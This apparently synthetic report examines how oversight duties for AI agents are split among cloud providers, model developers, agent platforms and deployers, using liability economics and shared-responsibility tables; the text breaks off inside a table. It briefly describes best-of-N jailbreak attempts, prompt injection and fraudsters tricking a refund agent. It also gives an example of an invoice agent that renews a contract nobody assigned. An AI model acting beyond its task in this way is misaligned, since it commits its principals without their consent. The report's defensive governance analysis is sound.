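# Allocating Oversight Responsibility Among Cloud Providers, Model Developers and Deployers

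## The parties, their duties and what each can see and stop

An AI system in use usually depends on several companies. A cloud provider supplies the computers, a model developer trained the model, and a deployer uses it for its own purposes. Overseeing the system means keeping it secure, watching what it does and limiting the harm it can cause. None of these companies can do all of that alone. Allocating oversight responsibility means deciding which company must do each part, who must answer for it and who pays when it goes wrong.

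Parts of the question are older than AI. Banks have long handed work and assets to outside firms, and cloud companies have divided security duties with their customers for years. Duties are harder to divide with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other software. An agent can send money or delete files, so a weakness in one company's product can lead to an action taken in another company's name.

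### Four roles, often fewer companies

The infrastructure provider supplies the computers, network and storage on which a model is trained or run. It is usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and decides its built-in safeguards. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital, shop or bank. If the system is an agent, an agent platform provider supplies the software that runs it, connects it to tools and enforces its permissions. European Union law and the industry group CoSAI (the Coalition for Secure AI) each use their own definitions.

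The agent platform is easy to overlook, but it turns a model's output into actions. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, gives the example of a coding agent. A model can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the agent's tools and permissions, and on the access that the computer, network and database allow.

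One company often fills several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, rents out computers, sells agent software and offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same catalogue as its own. Amazon's Bedrock service runs Amazon's models and those of other developers. For customers who use Anthropic's Claude models, Microsoft supplies the machines, log-in system, billing and agent software. Huang (2024) pointed out in *Reflections on NIST Symposium in September 2024, Part 2* that OpenAI develops models and is also a customer of Microsoft's cloud.

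These roles can conflict within one firm, as when Microsoft accepted Anthropic's terms for a new model, Claude Fable 5, as a seller but not as a deployer. In June 2026 it was selling the model to business customers while restricting its own employees from using it, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Its lawyers were still studying Anthropic's terms on keeping customers' data, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported, citing Reuters.

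### Three duties and three senses of "responsible"

Security is the duty to keep intruders out of machines, accounts, data and model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Monitoring is the duty to watch what the system and its users do, and to notice misuse or error. Risk control is the duty to decide what the system may do, including which tools it gets, how much it may spend, which actions need a person's approval and when to halt it. Halting a running system requires stop authority, which means having both a working switch and the contractual right to use it.

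Different companies can carry these duties for the same model. As a risk control, Anthropic lets customers use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock only if a person can review flagged conversations, but AWS's own reviewers do this monitoring, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

People use the word "responsible" for three different things. A company is responsible, in the narrow sense, when it has to do a task. It is accountable when it has to answer for the result, whoever did the work. It is liable when it has to pay or face punishment if the task fails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that customers are "responsible" for the data they and their end users put in and for the content that comes out. A bank could take this to mean that it must check the outputs, answer to an angry account holder, or cover the loss. It might reasonably accept one of these burdens and refuse another.

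### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose a bank runs an agent that reads customer complaints and issues refunds. In an ordinary arrangement, the bank buys access to a developer's model through a cloud company's catalogue and uses the same cloud company's agent software, so three companies fill the four roles.

A customer writes that the bank charged an overdraft fee twice. The bank's software sends the complaint, with instructions, to the model as a prompt. Machines in the cloud company's data centre run the model and return an output that requests a refund of 35 euros. The agent software checks that the agent has permission to call the refund tool and passes the request to the bank's ledger, which moves the money.

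The cloud company's machine records show that one customer used a certain number of processors for a few seconds. Someone who reads the prompt and the output, perhaps at the developer, sees a plausible complaint and a sensible reply. Neither the cloud company nor this reader can tell whether the bank really charged the fee twice. Even if the agent has pasted some account history into the prompt, an outside reader can't check it against the ledger. Someone at the bank has to make that check, because only the bank has access to the ledger.

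If 400 such complaints arrived in a week, all of them false, each would look ordinary on its own. Someone reading a month of stored prompts might notice the repeated phrasing, and the bank might notice that the refunds go to newly opened accounts. The cloud company would see only a slight increase in one customer's usage.

### What each company can see and stop

In this example, what each party can see depends on the arrangement under which the model runs. The agent platform provider's position changes least, because whoever operates the platform can usually record each tool call and block individual calls, wherever the model runs. The differences are large for the other parties.

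| Arrangement | Infrastructure provider | Model developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by its developer | Sees machine use. Can cut off the developer, and with it every customer. | Sees prompts and outputs, within the limits of its retention terms. Can refuse requests or close an account. | Sees its own records and the effects of each action. Can withdraw permissions or switch off the agent. |
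| Model sold through a cloud catalogue | Sees machine use; for some models also stores and reads prompts and outputs. Can suspend the customer. | Sees anything from nothing to every prompt, depending on the cloud and the model. Can set conditions of access. | Sees its own records and the effects of each action. Can withdraw permissions, switch off the agent or change clouds. |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Sees machine use and payment. Can shut off the machines. | Sees nothing after release. Cannot recall copies. | Sees whatever it logs, prompts and outputs included. Can stop, alter or replace the model. |
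| Developer's internal use of its own model | Sees the machine use of one large customer. Can shut off the machines. | Sees whatever it logs. Can stop any run. | Is the same company as the developer. |

When the developer hosts the model, it receives the text of each request, and its policy determines how long it keeps that text. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Anthropic used to let some business customers opt out of retention entirely. On 9 June 2026 it ended that option for its strongest models, and it now keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

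Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that text is stored because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is a "best-of-N" attack, which tries hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

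OpenAI doubts that this much storage is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August the company was testing a system with early customers that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. So far, only OpenAI claims that this signal can replace stored text. Microsoft's experience gives some reason for caution, since it warns customers who opt out of human review on its Azure OpenAI service that abuse detection may become less accurate.

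The catalogue arrangement, which the hypothetical bank uses, is the least predictable. Claude Fable 5, for example, is available on three clouds. On Bedrock, AWS stores all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may have its staff read what a classifier flags, and passes none of this data to Anthropic. AWS can promise not to share the data because it copies each model into accounts that only AWS operates and the developer cannot access.

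Google also logs everything for up to 30 days, but customers must agree to share the data with Anthropic under the terms in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Anthropic tells customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's tools and reviewers work on the data there, though neither company explicitly says so.

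On Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, Anthropic operates Claude and processes the prompts. Customers can choose between Azure's machines and Anthropic's (Anthropic, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*), but Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Anthropic remains the operator and an independent data processor. Even with the Azure option, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's reviewers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars the use of Claude through Foundry on these grounds. The post is anonymous and is weak evidence about banks in general, but the objection is a natural one for a bank.

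By contrast, Microsoft itself hosts the OpenAI models in the same catalogue. It does not share prompts and outputs with OpenAI, and its own authorised employees carry out any human review. The hypothetical bank could therefore change who reads its customers' complaints by switching only its cloud or only its model.

Who reviews the bank's prompts can also change without any action by the bank. In April 2026 AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or outputs. When Fable 5 arrived in June, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their data with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* criticized this change because security teams learned of it after the launch. By October AWS had replaced the sharing with its own review and described the sharing mode as a legacy setting with no effect.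 None of these changes applied to older Claude models. AWS keeps no prompts for Claude Opus 4.8, so if the bank uses that model, neither AWS nor Anthropic reviews stored conversations for patterns.

A developer can decide whether a cloud provider keeps logs, even when the developer doesn't see them. Anthropic decides which Bedrock customers may use Claude models without data retention. OpenAI decides the same for its flagship models on Google's cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Once OpenAI approves a request, Google stops storing prompts and responses but still records operational and billing data, such as response times and token counts (a measure of how much text went in and out). These records are roughly equivalent to "machine use", and nobody could detect a false refund from them.

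The deployer is best placed to judge the outcome, but it does not automatically have a good record of its agent's conversations. On Google's platform, the feature that writes requests and responses to the customer's own database is off by default. A bank that leaves it off and keeps no logs of its own may have a less complete record than its cloud provider does.

The power to stop activity is just as uneven. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks its terms or fails to answer questions sent to the account's email address. Google and Microsoft reserve similar rights. These powers are blunt. Le (2026), an Azure customer, complained on Microsoft's support forum that he had been unable to deploy any model for days, and a moderator replied that the platform's abuse detection had temporarily blocked his resource. One forum thread can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how much a single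 block can disable.

A block of that kind would stop the refund agent from paying legitimate refunds as well as false ones, and it would not recover money already paid. The bank could act more selectively. It could set the refund limit to zero and let the agent go on sorting complaints, or it could require a clerk's approval for any refund to an account less than a month old.

### Open weights and internal use

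An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Releasing a model this way "unbundles" control, in Buytaert's word, by separating roles that a hosted service keeps together. The developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls what it tells users about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on the files and who may download them. Another team may retrain the model for a special purpose. The firm that builds the product decides which data and tools the product can reach, which actions need approval and what goes into the logs. Buytaert notes that after release the developer cannot withdraw every copy, monitor use or ensure that its safeguards stay in place.

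If the hypothetical bank ran such a model on rented machines, it would gain privacy, but no developer would hold a month of prompts in which to spot the 400 similar complaints. The cloud company would ordinarily see only a tenant running processors and paying its bills. Because it would no longer be selling the model as a service, it would have no abuse classifier between the bank and the model, so the bank would have to install its own.

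Oversight can also be harder when upstream work is spread across many small contributors. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of discussions in Singapore among industry, government and academia, Norhashim notes that regulation tends to target large companies and may work less well on open-source projects with many independent contributors.

Internal use presents the opposite problem. A developer that runs its own model on its own code is both developer and deployer, and often supplies the agent software too. It can log everything and stop any run. But no customer keeps separate records to compare with the developer's, and the infrastructure provider, if it is a separate company, sees only machine use. Published documentation helps little here. Anthropic's retention policy covers customers and does not mention the company's own staff or agents. The table's entries for internal use are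 therefore inferred from the roles rather than taken from any provider's document, as are its entries for what an infrastructure provider sees when it only rents out machines.

### Whom to regulate

One of three simple answers to who should be responsible for oversight comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It wants regulators to focus on deployers because, in its view, they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, quotes this public comment in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

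Others would assign responsibility to the developer, which knows the most about the model and can test it before anyone uses it. In the same consultation, SaferAI asked AI laboratories for risk assessments and outside audits before deployment. ARC (the Alignment Research Center) wanted testers to be able to retrain a model while probing it for dangerous abilities. Both argued for duties on developers, which does not imply that deployers should have none.

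The case for giving infrastructure providers a role in oversight comes mainly from researchers who study the governance of computing power. The largest models need machines that few companies own, and those companies can switch the machines off.

In the refund agent case, each way of assigning responsibility has a problem. A rule for deployers alone covers the company that has the ledger, but not the developer, which can retrain a model that accepts every well-written complaint. If the rule covers only developers, it falls on a company that may never see the prompts when the model runs on Bedrock. The cloud provider can stop everything but cannot tell a true complaint from a false one.

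NTIA concluded that accountability should be shared. It wants developers to tell deployers what a model is for, and deployers to report back on their changes to it and its actual effects. This partly conflicts with the companies' interests. Norhashim records that developers try to limit their liability for what deployers do, while deployers try to avoid liability for whatever they cannot control. Banks are less able to avoid liability than most deployers because they are already directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems, so they have negotiated specific terms with developers.

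## How to decide which party should carry a duty

NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should share accountability, which leaves open which of them should do what. Economists have a method for deciding this, which they developed for harms such as car crashes and pollution, where several people could each have lowered the risk at different costs.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The method owes much to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on tort theory in fifty years. Tort law decides when someone who suffers harm can recover the loss from whoever caused it. Calabresi wanted it to minimise the total cost of accidents. According to Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, that total consists of the injuries, the precautions against them, and the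 costs of spreading losses and administering the system. Calabresi proposed to put less weight on fault and place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the reasoning as a formula. Let x be the amount spent on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the size of the harm. The best x is the one that minimises

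x + p(x)·H

An extra dollar of precaution is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected harm, p(x)·H, by more than a dollar. A company that must pay for the whole harm minimises x + p(x)·H, so self-interest leads it to choose the best level of spending on precaution, x. A company that bears only a share s of the harm minimises x + p(x)·s·H instead, so it spends too little.

The search for a single cheapest avoider relies on the assumption, which Shavell puts in a footnote, that each party can prevent the accident entirely by itself with one fixed precaution. If the bank could stop every false refund for $15,000, nobody else would need to spend anything. But most precautions only make an accident less likely, so it can be worth paying for more than one.

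### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that fraudsters will trick the refund agent into paying out $1,000,000 over a year. The developer can spend $15,000 to retrain the model to distrust complaints that follow a template, which cuts the chance of the loss from 10% to 6%. The bank can spend the same amount to have a clerk approve refunds to new accounts, which cuts it from 10% to 5%. The cloud company can spend $50,000 to build a monitor for unusual machine use, but this cuts it only from 10% to 9%, because false complaints hardly change the bank's usage.

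| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer | $15,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Bank | $15,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Cloud | $50,000 | 9% | $90,000 | $140,000 |
| Developer and bank | $30,000 | 3% | $30,000 | **$60,000** |
| Developer and cloud | $65,000 | 5.4% | $54,000 | $119,000 |
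| Bank and cloud | $65,000 | 4.5% | $45,000 | $110,000 |
| All three | $80,000 | 2.7% | $27,000 | $107,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both the bank and the developer act, though if only one company could have a duty, it should be the bank. Retraining the model prevents $40,000 of expected loss if the developer acts alone and $20,000 if the bank is already acting. Both figures exceed the cost of retraining, so a rule that names a single duty-holder would waste $5,000. If retraining cost $25,000, however, it would be best to rely on the bank's clerk alone.

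The cloud company should have no duty here, because with the other two parties acting, it would spend $50,000 to prevent $3,000 of expected loss. However, the example leaves out the cloud company's advantage that a single monitor might serve many customers. If the same $50,000 protected seventeen similar banks, it would prevent $51,000 of expected loss, slightly more than the monitor cost.

### Why splitting the loss is not enough

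Splitting the loss equally among the three companies looks fair, but it costs as much in total as leaving the whole loss with the bank. The false refunds come out of the bank's money first, so the developer and the cloud company would each reimburse a third. Each company then saves only a third of any loss it prevents. The bank's clerk lowers the expected loss by $50,000, which saves the bank $16,667, so the bank still pays $15,000 for the clerk. Retraining would prevent a further $20,000, but it would save the developer only $6,667, so the developer does nothing. The cloud company does nothing either. The total cost is $65,000 under both arrangements.

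An unequal split doesn't solve this. For the developer to act alongside the bank, it must bear at least 75% of the loss, because 75% of $20,000 is the $15,000 that retraining costs. By the same arithmetic, the bank must bear at least 50%. Those shares add up to 125%, so no split can make both act. If the developer bore 75% and the bank 25%, the bank would dismiss its clerk, and the total would rise to $75,000.

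This is an instance of a general result from Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that is easy to follow. Suppose that a team divides all its earnings among its members and can see the total but not how hard each member works. If earnings fall by a dollar, the team can't tell who slacked, so each member's pay must fall by enough to have deterred that member from slacking. When everyone is working at the best level, that means a cut of about a dollar each. A team of three would have to cut pay by about three dollars, but it has lost only one. Therefore, no way of dividing the earnings can get everyone to do the right amount of work if the shares must add up to exactly the total.

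The problem disappears if the shares don't have to add up to the total. In one scheme Border describes, each team member gets a fixed sum if the team reaches its target and nothing otherwise, and the remaining money leaves the team. Holmstrom thought an outsider should administer such a scheme. In the refund agent example, a regulator could act as the outsider and charge the developer and the bank $1,000,000 each for the same $1,000,000 loss. Both would then act, but they would also have a strong reason to hide losses from the regulator.

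The remedy also assumes that the parties don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that it does not generally work when they do. The best alternative in which the parties' shares still add up to the total is what he calls a "massacre" contract. It punishes everyone but one member when results are poor, so a bank seems unlikely to agree to it.

### Making each company answer for its own omission

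Courts have an easier solution, because they can consider what each party did as well as the loss. Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if its precautions fell short of a set standard. If only one party fell short, it pays for the whole loss, and if several did, they pay jointly. Shavell, crediting work by Landes and Posner from 1980, explains that this gives several independent parties the right incentives if the standards are right, because each party faces the whole loss if it falls short while the others meet their standards.

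In the example, if the developer skips the $15,000 retraining while the bank does its part, the developer faces a 5% chance of paying $1,000,000, an expected cost of $50,000. If the bank skips the clerk while the developer does its part, the bank faces an expected cost of $60,000. Both therefore act, and the total falls to $60,000. The cloud company owes nothing because it has no worthwhile precaution to take.

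This only works if someone can establish afterwards whether the developer retrained the model and whether a clerk approved the refunds. Without reliable records, a court can see the loss but not what each party did, which is the problem Holmstrom described in teams.

The rule also leaves the bank with an expected loss of $30,000 even when everyone takes the required care. The developer pays none of it, so it can ignore that loss when deciding how many banks to sell to. Shavell makes the same point about drivers, who under a negligence rule have reason to drive carefully but not to drive less. Strict liability, under which a party pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, makes a lone injurer take the remaining harm into account. With several injurers, the shared-loss problem returns.

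The companies could also settle the matter by contract. If the bank bears the whole loss, retraining is worth $20,000 to it and costs the developer $15,000, so any fee in between leaves both better off. A bargain is harder to reach when the developer has many customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one model provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Its investment benefits every firm, but it captures only part of that benefit in fees, so it may invest less than the firms would together be willing to pay for. The results are similar when the provider is liable for accidents.

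A regulator could set minimum safety standards, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, warn against setting them only for the firms that adapt a model. In their theoretical model, a weak standard for those firms alone can make the final product less safe than no regulation would. The developer knows that its customers must meet the standard anyway, so it can cut its own spending on safety. In one numerical example with three such customers, the rule lowered safety for two of them. Suitable standards for both the developer and its customers avoided the problem and improved safety.

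Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards reduce total safety investment only if they are strict enough to drive companies out of the market. Both results are theoretical, so how real developers would respond is an open question. But neither paper supports leaving the developer without a duty.

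### Where the calculation breaks down

The right allocation can depend on the initial chance of a fraud wave, which nobody knows to the nearest percentage point. If the bank acts, the developer's retraining is worth its cost only when that chance is above 7.5%. At 6%, the developer should do nothing and the bank should act alone. The result for the cloud company is less sensitive to the estimate. Even if the fraud were certain to happen, the company's monitor would prevent only $30,000 of expected loss once the other two had acted. A regulator that can't estimate the initial chance can still try a range of values and see which duties remain justified.

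Courts also need these probabilities to work out what level of care was worth taking. According to Shavell, companies that know the standard of care will tend to follow it even if courts set it somewhat too low or too high. If companies can't predict the standard, they tend to take too much care, to be safe.

It can be just as hard to prove which omission caused a loss. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of a harm that involves one company's training data, another's base model, a third's fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose) and a fourth's deployment of the result. The traditional legal test holds a defendant liable only if it was more than 50% likely to have caused the loss. Suppose the bank does its part but the developer skips retraining, which raises the chance of the loss from 3% to 5%. If the loss happens, there is only a 40% chance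 that the omission caused it, so the developer would pay nothing. Since the developer can predict this, it would never retrain the model.

Shavell discusses an alternative in which defendants pay in proportion to the likelihood that they caused the harm. The developer would owe 40% of the loss, or an expected $20,000, which is enough to make it act. But a court could set the share at 40% only if it knew the probabilities.

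Even a perfectly informed court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. If the developer in the example were a start-up with $200,000, skipping the retraining would expose it to an expected payment of only $10,000, and it would take the risk. Liability would deter it only if it had at least $300,000 in assets. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and discusses several remedies. The law can hold a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one that it has some control over, keep companies with few assets out of the activity, or require insurance. Insurance helps most when the insurer can observe precautions and set premiums to match. For a large enough disaster every company is judgment-proof, which is a reason to require precautions in advance.

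Jurors may make the problem worse. In the mock-jury experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), roughly a third of participants blamed the AI system itself, which has no money, in at least one scenario. Some of the blame also shifted to the victim or to the system's user, who usually has less money than the company that deployed it.

The victim may also be someone with no contract at all. Buyers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has some reason to make it safer even without liability. Strangers have no such influence. Suppose the fraudsters opened their accounts in the name of a woman who has never dealt with the bank, and she spends a year clearing her credit record. The bank and the developer can divide their own losses however they like, but their contract doesn't compensate her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic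 AI* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on contracts between providers and deployers. If the whole $1,000,000 loss fell on people like her and no law let them recover it, neither company would spend its $15,000. Together the companies would save $30,000, and the strangers' expected loss would rise from $30,000 to $100,000.

Finally, a duty is useless if the company that has it cannot see the problem. On Bedrock, AWS does not share the prompts for Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic, so Anthropic could not notice 400 complaints with the same phrasing. A duty to look for them would cost Anthropic money without changing p, though it could still retrain the model. Duties therefore need to be assigned separately for each precaution, because a company may be able to take one but not another.

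The same applies to people inside a company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the employee who approves an agent's last step can face liability while the designer of the memory component that caused the error does not. The bank's clerk would be in this position if the agent showed her the wrong account history.

Companies shouldn't be able to escape a duty by choosing not to look. A bank that leaves logging switched off can't see its agent's conversations, but it could turn logging on at little cost. Shavell reports a similar criticism, that excusing companies for accidents they could not foresee gives them less reason to inform themselves. A fairer test is what the company could have seen at reasonable cost.

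### A proposed rule for agents

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts. They use "delegation right" to mean an account holder's right to let an agent use the account on her behalf, for instance to shop or send messages. They ask whether the website or the user should control such access. They prefer a certification system, in which a website would have to admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and could refuse the rest.

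One proposal would make whichever party is "best positioned to prevent, monitor, or control" a risk liable for it.

| Party | Main responsibilities proposed by Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the agent's permitted scope, unsafe automation under its control, privacy breaches, missing logs, misleading safety claims, and ignoring a user's withdrawal of permission or a website's rate limits |
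| Host platform (the website or service) | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, refusals without recorded reasons, and negligence in basic log-in or interface security |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, using a sound agent for unlawful ends, and overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, unmanaged conflicts of interest, and failure to update standards after risks become known |

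Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their model does not derive a unique liability rule. The model concerns how control over access affects each side's willingness to invest, and the table is a proposal consistent with it. The table has no row for the model developer or the cloud company. It is also generous to account holders, who are responsible mostly for knowing or deliberate misconduct. That may suit a shopper, but the account holder's row does not cover a bank that carelessly gives its agent too high a refund limit.

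The principle can apply to several companies at once. For the refund agent, the bank is best placed to prevent a false payment, because it has the ledger. If the agent uses Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, AWS is best placed to monitor a month of prompts, because it already stores them. The cost calculation can help choose between the bank and AWS, or show that both should act. Searching stored prompts for repeated phrasing could well be cheaper and more effective than the $50,000 usage monitor in the example. AWS might then have a duty that a cloud company renting out bare machines would not.

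## Shared-responsibility tables from cloud computing

Cloud companies already use shared-responsibility tables to assign precautions one by one. Each row lists a part of a computer system and shows whether the cloud company or its customer must look after it. Several organisations have adapted these tables to AI, and the latest versions also cover agents.

### How the cloud table works

A company with its own data centre has to secure everything in it. If it moves to the cloud, it hands over some of that work, and how much depends on what it buys. Rented machines, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS), come with little more than processors, storage and a network. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds an operating system and tools on which customers build their own applications. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as an email program. In simplified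 form, the table looks like this:

| Part of the system | Finished software (SaaS) | Platform (PaaS) | Rented machines (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, accounts and access | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Application | Provider | Shared | Customer |
| Operating system | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Buildings and machines | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The customer's share of responsibility grows from left to right. A bank that buys finished email software must decide who gets an account and what they may send. If it builds its own application on a platform, it must also write secure code. If it rents machines, it must install the operating system's security updates as well. The top row stays the same throughout because, according to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, customers always keep responsibility for their data, accounts, access management and "endpoints",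 such as the laptops employees use to log in.

AWS describes the same division as security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's responsibility, and security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. It still uses this wording for agents in *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the security guide for one of its agent services.

The tables assign each security task to the party that controls the relevant part of the system. AWS can guard its buildings, but it can't know which bank employee should see which file. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid gives the example of a customer who copies data from AWS to Salesforce, a maker of business software. Each provider is responsible for the security of its infrastructure while it holds the data, and the customer is responsible for the decision to copy the data. Customers can still fail at their part, as Capital One did in 2019 when a misconfigured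 firewall exposed data the company kept on AWS.

### Adding AI to the table

Manral (2023) proposed an early shared-responsibility table for AI in *Generative AI*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. He kept the three kinds of cloud service and added duties such as checking the training data and filtering prompts. A customer who rents machines does both. On a platform such as Azure OpenAI, the provider secures the model and its training data, and the provider and customer divide the filtering.

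Manral's table has only two parties, so it is hard to apply when a company buys finished software. He gives application security and much of the prompt filtering to the "AI service user", a term that covers anyone who builds applications on a provider's AI service. If a bank buys a chatbot from a software firm that uses OpenAI's model, it's unclear whether this user is the bank or the software firm.

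Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers. The platform layer contains the model, the machines that run it and a filter for harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer connects the model to data and other software. The usage layer covers who uses the system and how, including acceptable-use rules and staff training. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as its own Copilots, which leave them the least to secure.

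In its general cloud guidance, Microsoft also makes customers accountable for reducing the risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text that a model processes. Customers who build an application can limit what it reads and does, but those who buy a Copilot have fewer options. Microsoft also assumes in its usage layer that a person is typing requests, so the layer is a rather poor fit for an agent that works through a queue of complaints overnight.

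The CSA has since produced the much larger AI Controls Matrix, which distributes 247 control objectives among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider (roughly, the agent platform provider), application provider and customer. Much of the work is the same for each role. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) requires model, orchestration and application providers each to commission an independent assessment at least once a year. Each assessment covers only the provider's own part of the system, so three companies could pass without anyone testing how their parts work together.

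The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) designed the matrix for AI services in general. Agents raise further questions about accountability because they can keep memories, hand tasks to other agents and use tools at several companies. The CSA's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) maps the five roles onto ten layers of an agent system and introduces an "Agent Owner". The owner is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability, even when the agent passes work to a sub-agent. The bank is the natural owner of the refund agent, so an account holder who lost money could complain to the bank without knowing whose software had failed.

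### AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI

AWS had not published a shared-responsibility table for AI by 26 May 2026, according to CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). It does publish the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts agents into four categories. The first covers systems that only read data, follow a fixed path and wait for a person to start them (Huang, 2025, *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*). The matrix helps a customer judge how much protection an agent needs, but the customer still has to work out which company should provide it.

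AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* points out that people review the output of ordinary generative AI before they use it, whereas agents act at machine speed. TecnoAndroid reports that AWS gives whoever assembles the system final responsibility for the agent's behaviour and permissions, and recommends controls outside the agent. For example, a refund limit in a bank's ledger would hold even if a fraudster persuaded the model to ignore its instructions.

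Anthropic's guidance lists four parts of an agent: the model, the tools, the environment (where the agent runs and what it can reach there), and the "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines "harness" more broadly, as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself.

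Anthropic calls each part on its list a potential point of oversight but doesn't assign any of them to a company. Backslash Security, a security vendor, presents the list as a division of ownership in which the model provider owns only the model. That reading goes beyond Anthropic's text. It also fits Anthropic's business badly, because Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and supplies much more than the model to anyone who uses it.

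OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) comes closer to a division of duties, which depends on who operates the agent and its harness. If a bank runs both on its own infrastructure, it manages the software, credentials and access, while the model provider runs the model and processes whatever the bank sends. If the provider runs the agent platform, it is usually responsible for securing the service and keeping customers separate from one another. The bank still decides who can use the agent, which data the agent can reach and when a person must approve an action. In either case the deployer "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI sells models and agent software to deployers, so it has an interest in holding them responsible.

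Its guide also gives an example of what the cloud table misses. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier is on the approved list, the amount is within the limit, the machines are secure, and the agent has used the right account. But renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. Every responsibility in the cloud table could have been met, because no row covers whether an action is part of the assigned task.

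### CoSAI's layers, roles and levels

CoSAI's framework is the most detailed attempt to divide duties among several companies. Contributors from Cisco, Meta, IBM, Anthropic and other firms worked on it for about a year. The framework splits an AI system into five layers and assigns eight roles to them.

| Layer | What it covers | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Regulation, policies and how people use the system | AI system governance; AI system users |
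| Information | Data, and which of it agents may reach | Data provider |
| Application | The product built around the model | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider |
| Platform | The machines and services that run the model | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider |

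A bank that built the refund agent itself would be the application developer as well as the user and the governing body. It would rent the remaining layers from others.

CoSAI wants "exactly one accountable party per component" so that companies can't blame one another after an incident. It leaves liability to law and contracts, so a company can be accountable in CoSAI's sense without owing the victim anything.

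For agents, the allocation also depends on how much freedom the agent has. CoSAI adapts the six levels that the car industry uses for driving automation:

| Level | What people do | CoSAI's example | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Do all the work, using information from the system | Search | End user or organisation |
| L1 | Start each action | Code completion | End user or organisation |
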